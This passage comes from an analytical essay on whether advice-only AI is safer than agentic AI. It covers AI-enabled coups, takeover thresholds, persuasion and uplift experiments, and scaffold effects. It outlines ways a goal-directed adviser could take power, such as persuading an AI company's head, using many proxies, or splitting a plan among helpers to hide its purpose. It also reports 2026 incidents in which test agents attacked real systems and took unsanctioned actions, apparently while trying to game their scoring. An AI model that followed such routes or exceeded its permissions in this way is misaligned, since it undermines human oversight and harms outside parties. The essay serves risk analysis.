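An important exception arises when many people who have to act together already rely on the same adviser. Davidson and colleagues describe an army in which most personnel use one AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support in the military and has practically succeeded. Soldiers who might have resisted do nothing because they believe the others have already given in. Real coups often succeed by creating this impression.

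People give the orders in that scenario, but a goal-directed adviser could do the same without a hacker. It would not need to be unusually persuasive, because its readers would already trust it and would have little time to check with thousands of colleagues. The danger would come from the positions its readers held and from all of them receiving the same advice at once.

### When people supply the goals

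A system with no goals could also help somebody who has them. Carlsmith doesn't count a model that writes an excellent business plan as planning in the relevant sense unless it chooses its output to promote an objective of its own. The same kind of model might write an excellent plan for seizing a country for a person who wants to do it.

Davidson and colleagues name three developments that could make coups more likely, even in established democracies. First, leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Second, somebody might build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. Both are most dangerous when AI systems do the work of a government or army. Third, somebody might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design. Such access can be dangerous even if the AI only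 gives advice.

A head of state with such an adviser could use it to win elections, form alliances and find legal loopholes, dismantling checks on power one at a time with a plausible excuse for each step. The leader might not plan a coup at first. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an AI without safeguards could point out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's existing aims, and then work out how to do it.

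A few people may be enough to carry out such a plan. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all without advanced AI. In 1967, 60 troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can win if no one else intervenes, so advice about whom to recruit and when to move could help a great deal. However, coups are rare in mature democracies, and these cases don't show how much an adviser would help there.

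A takeover threshold needs a different definition when people supply the goals. If a general already has a 10% chance of seizing power without help, the AI capability needed for a 10% chance is zero. The definition should instead use uplift, which is how much an AI adviser adds to the general's own chances.

The uplift also depends on how good everyone else's advisers are. If courts, legislators and rival politicians had equally good ones, they could see what the leader was doing and resist it. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about one group getting far ahead. They cite an estimated 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates its own research and development. A developer with a four-month lead could then be as far ahead of its rivals as the original ChatGPT was of GPT-2,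 an OpenAI model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent page. The same adviser might be dangerous if only one leader had it and much less so if everybody did, so measuring the model's capability alone wouldn't show how dangerous it was.

Such a coup is a human takeover, not an AI takeover in Bales's sense. It also gives control over only one country rather than all of humanity, although Davidson and colleagues think that whoever seized power in the country leading in AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

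A human takeover could still turn into an AI takeover if the system had hidden goals. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would probably make it very easy for a misaligned system to take that power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. The argument is most convincing when AI systems carry out the coup. A leader who only took advice from an AI would still rely on human followers, who could switch it off. But a leader who owed their power to that advice might be as reluctant to overrule the AI as the managers in Sotala's story of the corporation.

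Restricting AI to advice protects people least when a leader wants the plan. In the earlier cases, much of the protection came from readers who might refuse to follow harmful advice, but here the main reader is the leader who asked for it. The AI doesn't have to disguise the plan or win anyone's trust, and letting the leader inspect it first only helps the leader improve it.

The restriction would still prevent some coups. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage one with military AI. Three use autonomous weapons already in service and exploit a flawed chain of command, secret loyalties or security holes. In the fourth, someone secretly uses AI to design and manufacture a private army. None of these would be possible if every AI system could only advise. A coup leader would need human soldiers, who have often refused to take part in coups, and would have to rely on human officials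 and workers to stay in power.

The remaining risk is the older kind of coup, but much better planned. Preventing it depends on who receives the AI's advice and what the AI will help with. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to assist with coups and giving many people access to the best strategic advice. They also want developers to keep and review records, because a single conversation about gaining political influence can look like ordinary lobbying, and its purpose may become clear only over many sessions.

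### Thresholds for a fixed scenario

Someone who believes in takeover thresholds can reply to all of the arguments above that the threshold may vary with the world's defences, the readers, the number of copies and the mix of abilities. Once all of these are fixed, along with the chance of success, there should be a minimum capability that is enough, just as water has a definite boiling point at any given altitude. This reply would hold even if Carlsmith is right that no general threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

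In a fixed scenario, the threshold is the capability needed for the easiest available route. Suppose an AI could take over by breaking into computer networks at a capability of 50, or by persuading a group of officials at 65. An agent can use either route but an adviser can use only persuasion, so their thresholds differ by 15. If better security raises the capability needed to break into the networks to 90, persuasion becomes the agent's easiest route too. Both thresholds are then 65 and the gap is zero. A shrinking gap can therefore mean that agents have become safer while advisers are as dangerous as before.

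Thresholds worked out this way would also go out of date. Carlsmith expects future defences to use AI, so an estimate based on today's defences could be too low in a few years. It could also become too high if governments came to rely on a single adviser.

A developer who releases an AI adviser to the public faces many scenarios and doesn't know who will read its advice. Averaging the thresholds for those scenarios would be a mistake. Suppose that an adviser serves 100 ministries, any one of which could give it a path to power, and that it would need a capability of 90 to manipulate 99 of them but only 60 to manipulate the last. The average threshold is 89.7, but an adviser with a capability of 60 would already be dangerous if it could tell which ministry it was able to manipulate.

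## How far advice moves people: experiments on persuasion and uplift

How capable an AI adviser must be to bring about a takeover depends on whether people believe its advice, act on it, and carry it out well enough for the plan to work. Researchers have tested each of these steps with human participants, but never for anything close to a takeover.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of persuasion so far. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The partner was either a human or a leading AI model, and the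 researchers didn't tell people which. Another group chatted with an AI about something neutral, which showed how much ratings changed without persuasion.

The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A third group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

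| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but it made little difference. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

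Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely tracked how far opinions moved. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who received a larger share of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

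So these models won by supplying more arguments, and the experiments provide no evidence that they had found wording that would persuade any reader. Tailoring arguments to the reader may also help less than one would expect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier political study by Hackenburg's group in which fitting arguments to a person's background or opinions added little compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. It also cites work on advertising and health messages in which tailoring did help.

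Most of the effect then faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It is impressive that a 14-minute chat had any effect months later, but two points on a 100-point scale is small. People may consult an adviser every day, though, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

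### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment tested requests for donations. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

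*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which is as large as the effects of many face-to-face campaigns. The experiments found no sign that an AI that is good at changing opinions is also good at getting people to act. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight ways to get a signature, even though it was among the best ways to change minds.

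The effects were smaller when an action required money or effort. Donations to the organisation behind the petition rose by about 8p. People could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks than the others. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

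The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't. An adviser would therefore find it easier to get sympathisers to act than to get opponents to help. Hardly anyone sympathises with an AI takeover, but many might sympathise with one of the small, innocent-looking steps in the plans Armstrong imagined.

### When people follow advice they asked for

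Reported compliance is much higher when people have sought advice than in these experiments, where participants had not asked anyone to change their minds. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the UK's AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants, in which people discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. The figure was still 62% among people with the most severe problems, and above 60% for advice that an automated grader classed as high-stakes.

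Those numbers probably overstate how much the AI changed anyone's behaviour. In a control group that had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the AI's advice. Participants had picked the problem themselves, so good advice mostly served aims they already had, and some would have done the same anyway. Nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed choices directly by asking 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven investments, with a real bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by an AI, and could revise their first choice. After seeing it, 81% made some change. Nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but on average they went only about halfway.

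Choi and colleagues measured the overall influence of the advice by placing every portfolio on a scale with the cautious recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. If everyone had copied the AI, the two groups would have ended up 1 unit apart. They ended up 0.37 apart, or about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation had no detectable effect on its influence.

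It is sensible to move halfway toward a second opinion about investments. Many other plans would fail if people followed them only halfway, because doing half the steps of a delicate procedure may achieve nothing. An adviser with a secret aim would need either people who follow its advice much more closely or a plan that still works when people alter it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to follow better advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. This suggests that people stop listening to an adviser below some minimum level of competence. Above that level, influence may grow only slowly with capability. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own forecast with an algorithm's, and the weight they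 gave the algorithm depended only weakly on how much better informed it was. If that holds generally, an adviser could become far more capable without its readers deferring to it much more, which would make the gap between adviser and agent large.

But these are mostly single encounters with an unfamiliar system, and people might defer much more to an adviser that has been right for years, as the managers do in Sotala's story of the corporation. In Akbulut's own experiment, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days, which is still very short compared with the years in Sotala's story. How competent, useful and close they found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

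Longer contact doesn't guarantee much either. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in 2024, which 81 people completed. They had to log their meals every day and talk to the chatbot at least five times a week. The features that used a language model had little or no effect on what people ate, how they felt or how much they used the chatbot, even though they had volunteered to record their diet. However, the trial was small and the models were old.

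### Advice in unskilled hands

A willing reader may still be unable to do what the advice requires. The best evidence on this comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials they needed.

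The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but in the main analysis that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate, left it unchanged or more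 than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much larger effect. They predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

Part of the shortfall came from how participants used the AI. Two-fifths of those with access never sent it a picture of their work, though it could have examined one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells, and they grew less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping.

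The advice was also faulty. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice had no way of noticing. An agent built on the same models would have made the same mistakes, and it would have needed a robot or a person to handle the samples. The result shows that these models were far from dangerous as advisers to novices, but it is weaker evidence about the gap between tool and agent AI, since an agent might have failed too.

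In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models often scored higher working alone than when a novice used them. This is direct evidence that, on some problems, an AI that must work through people can do less than one that needn't.

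According to the comparison of human trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), both studies used models from about the same period. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.) The difference between a fourfold gain and one of about 1.4-fold therefore has more to do with the tasks and measures than with progress in AI. The two other laboratory trials in the comparison had eight and ten participants, too few to be conclusive. Uplift does seem to grow with capability, though, since the paper also lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's performance by 2.53 and the smaller Sonnet 4 by 1.70.

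Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. Those models might make fewer errors with DNA, and more people now know how to question an AI. Hong and colleagues say that their result is not an estimate of the worst case. We can also learn little from it about skilled users. A trained biologist can spot a wrong sequence and is already skilled at lab work, and an AI that chose its helpers would be unlikely to start with undergraduates who had never used a pipette.

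### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI might not need to be much more persuasive than people are, because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of whole countries with human abilities. An AI could do the same through a human proxy, or preferably many, and put more effort into whichever ones made progress. The writer expects a superintelligent AI to find faster routes, and offers the dictators only as proof that at least one route exists.

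The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who thought there was something like an efficient market for power. In an efficient market nobody finds easy bargains, because others have already bought them. Power might be similarly hard to gain, because anyone who tries a new method alerts people who then resist. An intruder can take control of a computer system suddenly, but people in a society notice that something odd is happening and push back.

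The writer answers that this market has failed in times of crisis often enough for revolutions to be common. Lenin made little progress for years until a war gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for one. Luck clearly played a part, but the writer thinks it can't explain everything, because the people who became dictators wanted power far more openly than most, and some had written down their plans years before.

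Having many proxies would also reduce the need for luck. If 1,000 ambitious politicians each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of seizing power with an AI's help, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. Their chances would not be independent, however, because politicians in one country compete for the same office, and every government would be on guard after the first few attempts.

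Lenin and Napoleon are also the wrong kind of example, because they were commanders rather than advisers. Their followers could see them, and they could reward or punish those followers directly. A closer parallel would be a courtier who ruled through a king, but the essay discusses none. A proxy who wins power with an AI's help can stop taking its advice, so the AI would have to remain persuasive even after the proxy had an army. The examples do show that human-level ability is sometimes enough to take power, but the chance of success is low. For every Lenin there were a great many failed revolutionaries, so an adviser could not count on a 90% chance from this evidence.

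One reader of the essay suspected that persuasion would be among the last skills at which AI surpassed people, because evolution has shaped people for it and not for mathematics. The debating experiments are evidence against this, at least for written persuasion. Another reader asked what an AI would do with its influence if it still needed people to run the power stations. The reply was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could replace the workers.

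Daniel Kokotajlo expected a much less dramatic change when he wrote the speculative essay *Persuasion Tools* for the Center on Long-Term Risk. GPT-3 was then the newest landmark in language models. He thought AI would get better at persuasion gradually and defences would improve too, so the overall balance would not shift very far. He did not rule out more extreme outcomes, and he thought small shifts mattered, giving the example of a tool that makes a political message spread 10% better. If each reader passes a message on to 1.1 people instead of one, it reaches almost seven times as many new readers in the twentieth round.

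He worried most that this would damage a society's judgement. Political and religious movements would use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, leaving fewer ideologies, held more stubbornly. People would become worse at noticing problems of any kind, including dangerous AI. This would not itself be a takeover, but it could make a later one easier.

AI has improved at persuasion faster than the "gradual and slow" pace he forecast. In 2021 a system built for debating couldn't match professional debaters, and by 2025 general-purpose models were beating champions in text. But their lead over the champions is under five points on a 100-point scale, and almost all of the effect is gone within a year, which looks more like Kokotajlo's modest shift than mass conversion. So far, people have been protected mostly by returning to their earlier views. There is less evidence of the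 defences he hoped for. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, and their own participants could rarely tell when an AI was feeding them false claims.

### Costly, lasting and secret help

A takeover through advice would probably need some people to take serious risks for months without telling anyone. None of the experiments tested anything close to this. The largest sum at stake in the donation test was £1, and no ethics board would let researchers try to persuade people to betray their employers. In informal role-plays known as AI-box experiments, one person plays a confined AI and another plays its guard. Some guards agreed to release the AI, but every player was human and most of the transcripts remain private.

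The average shift in opinion is a poor guide to whether an AI could recruit people into a conspiracy. An average shift of five points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that one person in 20 swung from complete opposition to complete support. The two would have much the same effect on an election, but only the second would help a conspiracy, because a few devoted helpers can do things that a million mildly sympathetic readers can't.

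Fraud gives a better idea of what text can get the most susceptible people to do. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend strangers online for weeks or months before steering them into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from inside these operations, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work. Early on, the scammers move their targets to private messaging apps, where outsiders are less likely to interfere. Targets often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. So some people will make large sacrifices over a long period, mostly in private, for someone they know only through text.

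The same researchers tested whether an AI could do the work. For a week, 22 participants chatted with two partners, one a human and the other a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The study was very small, the request was nothing like handing over one's savings, and the participants believed that both partners were human. Common safety filters flagged none of the researchers' romance-baiting conversations, presumably because friendly talk looks harmless.

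Scammers contact huge numbers of people, drop most of them and keep those who are lonely and have money. An AI that wanted to take over would have less choice, because it would need helpers with rare skills or access, who may not be the people most easily deceived. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies partly on reports of users who have wrecked their own lives under the influence of a chatbot, and concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. One commenter imagined a likeable AI surrounded by devoted engineers and security experts, but observed that such people seem unusually resistant to becoming attached to a chatbot.

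The essay's more worrying suggestion is that an AI should start with the head of an AI company, who already believes in the technology and has a reason to think well of the company's own model. Persuading that person would put the company's staff, code and customers within reach, and the AI would need to persuade very few people. The capability threshold for takeover would then depend heavily on that one person and on whether colleagues could step in, as it would with the person who controls a nuclear arsenal.

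People can also help an AI adviser without knowing it. Employees do difficult and confidential work for years because they think it is legitimate and their employer pays them. An adviser whose plan looked like ordinary business could use that cooperation, and would then need less skill at persuasion and more at planning.

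## What an AI gains by acting directly

An agent can carry out many steps itself that an AI that only advises would need a willing person to do. The most direct way to measure this advantage would be to give one model the same practical job twice, first with the power to act and then with only the ability to advise a person. Most published comparisons leave out the person and measure how far a model's score falls when researchers switch off its tools.

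### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% of them correctly without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results. DeepSeek reported a larger gain for its V4-Pro model, from 42.7% without tools to 60.0% with them, as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

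These tools helped the models work out answers. A developer could give an adviser much of the same help by supplying a stored copy of the web and a sealed computer for running code. The gap between an adviser and an agent depends on tools that change things in the world, such as those that send messages, rent servers or move money, and these don't help a model answer exam questions.

Even tools for finding information don't always help. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), the only tool let models look up sections of a patient's record. Five of six models scored between 2.5 and 20.3 percentage points higher when they used it, and the sixth didn't improve. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), agents that work with images as well as text often scored about as well with their tools disabled, partly because many tool calls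 only confirmed what the model had already worked out.

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reports that most models did worse on chip-design tasks as agents than when they just wrote out the answer. As agents, they had to find the relevant files and edit them by typing commands, which gave them more ways to fail.

The value of tools seems to depend on both the model and the task. In *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026), tools consistently helped GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model. In one set-up, they raised the average score of the stronger GPT-5-mini by only 1%, because it could already answer many of the science, medicine and mathematics questions unaided. Tools mattered most on tasks that required external actions, where replacing one set of tools with a better one improved the stronger model's results by about 8% to 23%, depending on the software that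 ran it. If larger models follow the same pattern, a lack of tools will harm an adviser's answers less as models improve, but being unable to act will limit it just as much as before.

### The effect of the scaffold

Comparing a chatbot with an agent also picks up the effect of the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. This effect can be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and aims players have to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. At a low reasoning-effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3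 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, also from retaining its reasoning and condensing its history.

Both scaffolds let Astra make moves, so the 37-point difference shows the value of memory, not of the power to act. An AI that only gives advice could have the same memory. It could probably match Astra's score if someone typed in every move it dictated, because the games wait for the player and ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting moves, not time.

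In a further test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sealed environment where it could run its own code. The model wrote programs to read the board, search for solutions and check its predictions. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with the results of people, who had no such tools.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. All the scaffolds provided tools, though one used a different web browser. After Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, changing the scaffold changed the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus was the most capable of the three Anthropic models and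 gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on those tasks. Anyone who compares two commercial products to estimate what an AI gains by acting could therefore mistake the effect of a better scaffold for the effect of acting.

### Tools measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for improvements of this kind, the *compute-equivalent gain*. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to improve its performance as much as the technique does. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds five points to a model's score, and access to a web browser adds 15. The browser is then worth three doublings, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 8.

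Most of the techniques in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a 20-fold increase would. Techniques that required further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures are not reliable estimates of the gap on the compute scale, because tool use was only one of five kinds of technique in the review. The others were prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions and generating new training data, and developers can use all of those to improve an adviser. The figures also describe models from 2023 or earlier.

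The newer comparisons described above give their results as points on particular tests. Starace also cites one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems when researchers made little effort to draw out its abilities, and 62.2% when they made more. To convert that rise into an equivalent amount of training compute, we would need to know how much extra training would have had the same effect.

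### What it costs to work through people

Software development gives better evidence about how much human steps limit the gains from AI, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools led to about 17 times as many lines of code and 180% more commits, which are saved batches of changes. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and issued only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program.

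Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had risen, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the marketplaces.

They attribute the pattern to bottlenecks at the stages that people still perform, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple model with that elasticity, giving the two equal weight, is

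output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort and both start at 1. The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26% unless people also do more.

If a takeover plan worked like this, an adviser would soon reach a point where better advice barely improved the plan's chances. There might then be no level of capability that gave the adviser a high chance of success. An agent could escape this limit only by replacing the people. The agents in the study had not done so, since people still reviewed and released their work. The figures therefore show how much the remaining human steps held back agents as well as advisers.

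The study allows a rough comparison of advisers and agents. An autocomplete tool resembles an adviser because it suggests code that the developer can accept or ignore. Adopting one raised releases by 10%, while adopting agents that write and edit code alongside the developer raised them by 20%. But the agents also came later and used better models, so the power to act probably explains only part of the difference.

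People can remove some of the delay by checking less. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers. The average developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

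The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewers covered rose from 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of code changes that reversed earlier ones, though they warn that this measure misses many defects. Their preferred estimate is a 46% rise in output, but they are unsure how much of the rise AI caused, since developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. They expect smaller effects at most companies, because the one they studied paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment.

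*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a less consistent pattern among 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI authorship, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed that difference. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was only about 50% before agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

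A reviewer who approves an AI's work without reading it adds delay but almost no protection. Where this is normal, an AI that only gives advice has almost as much influence as one that acts directly over anything its proposals can change, such as a company's code.

### When a helper is worth more than the power to act

People also supply skills that a model lacks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, but OpenAI concluded that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex work. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but the agents spent very little of that effort on high-level planning.

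An example shows when human help can be more useful to an AI than the ability to act directly. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. An agent carries out the steps alone. An adviser writes instructions, of the same quality as the agent's work, for a willing helper who corrects half of the adviser's mistakes but spoils 2% of the steps through their own.

| Steps the model gets right | Agent's chance of success | Chance for adviser and helper |
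|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 24% |
| 96% | 44% | 45% |
| 99% | 82% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 67% |

The helper is an advantage when the model gets fewer than about 96% of the steps right, and a handicap when it gets more right. Something similar happened in advanced chess, where human partners at first improved the programs' play and later made it worse.

The size of the gap in this example depends on the required chance of success. For a 20% chance, the agent has to get 92% of the steps right, but the adviser needs only 88%, so the gap is negative. For a 70% chance, the agent needs 98%, and no adviser is good enough, because the helper's mistakes limit the chance of success to 67% even if the advice is perfect.

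The example produces a negative gap because it gives a helper only to the adviser, so the earlier argument that an agent has every option an adviser has does not apply. An agent that could call on the same person would do at least as well, provided it knew when to ask. Real agents may not know, and the chip-design results suggest that giving a model more ways to act can make it perform worse. A weak model might therefore achieve more as an adviser to a good engineer than as an agent working alone.

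The quality of the helper matters just as much. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, biology novices using the models often got worse results than the models did alone. In the example, a helper who corrected nothing and spoiled 2% of the steps would hold the AI back at every level of capability.

An AI adviser planning a takeover would have trouble finding helpers as good as OpenAI's researchers, who understand their agents' work and want it to succeed. Somebody who understands a takeover plan well enough to correct half its mistakes can probably see its purpose. The adviser could hide the purpose by dividing the plan among many people, but each of them would then see too little to catch mistakes in how the pieces fit together. It would have less difficulty with somebody who wanted the outcome, such as a leader planning a coup.

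### Agents on real systems in 2026

METR independently investigated July's breach of Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI was testing had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure.

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which one of seven models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

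AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and it was uncertain whether they understood that their targets were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation also found cases, and that some of the models' attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

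An advice-only system could not have done any of this by itself. It could have explained an attack to a user or hidden harmful code in an answer, but somebody would have had to run the code. It also could not have approached the project's maintainer, who had not asked it for anything. Hundreds of such systems could have coordinated only if their developer let them exchange messages or people passed messages between them.

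Even so, the agent that submitted the harmful code needed a person's approval, as an adviser would have. Being able to act let it reach someone who could give that approval, but it still had to persuade them.

None of these agents came close to taking over the world. On the evidence METR and AISI gathered, the agents were trying to do well on tests rather than gain lasting power. They also depended on computers that other people controlled. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert. To gain lasting control, the agents would have had to keep running after people discovered them, obtain their own money and hardware, and withstand whatever governments and companies did in response.

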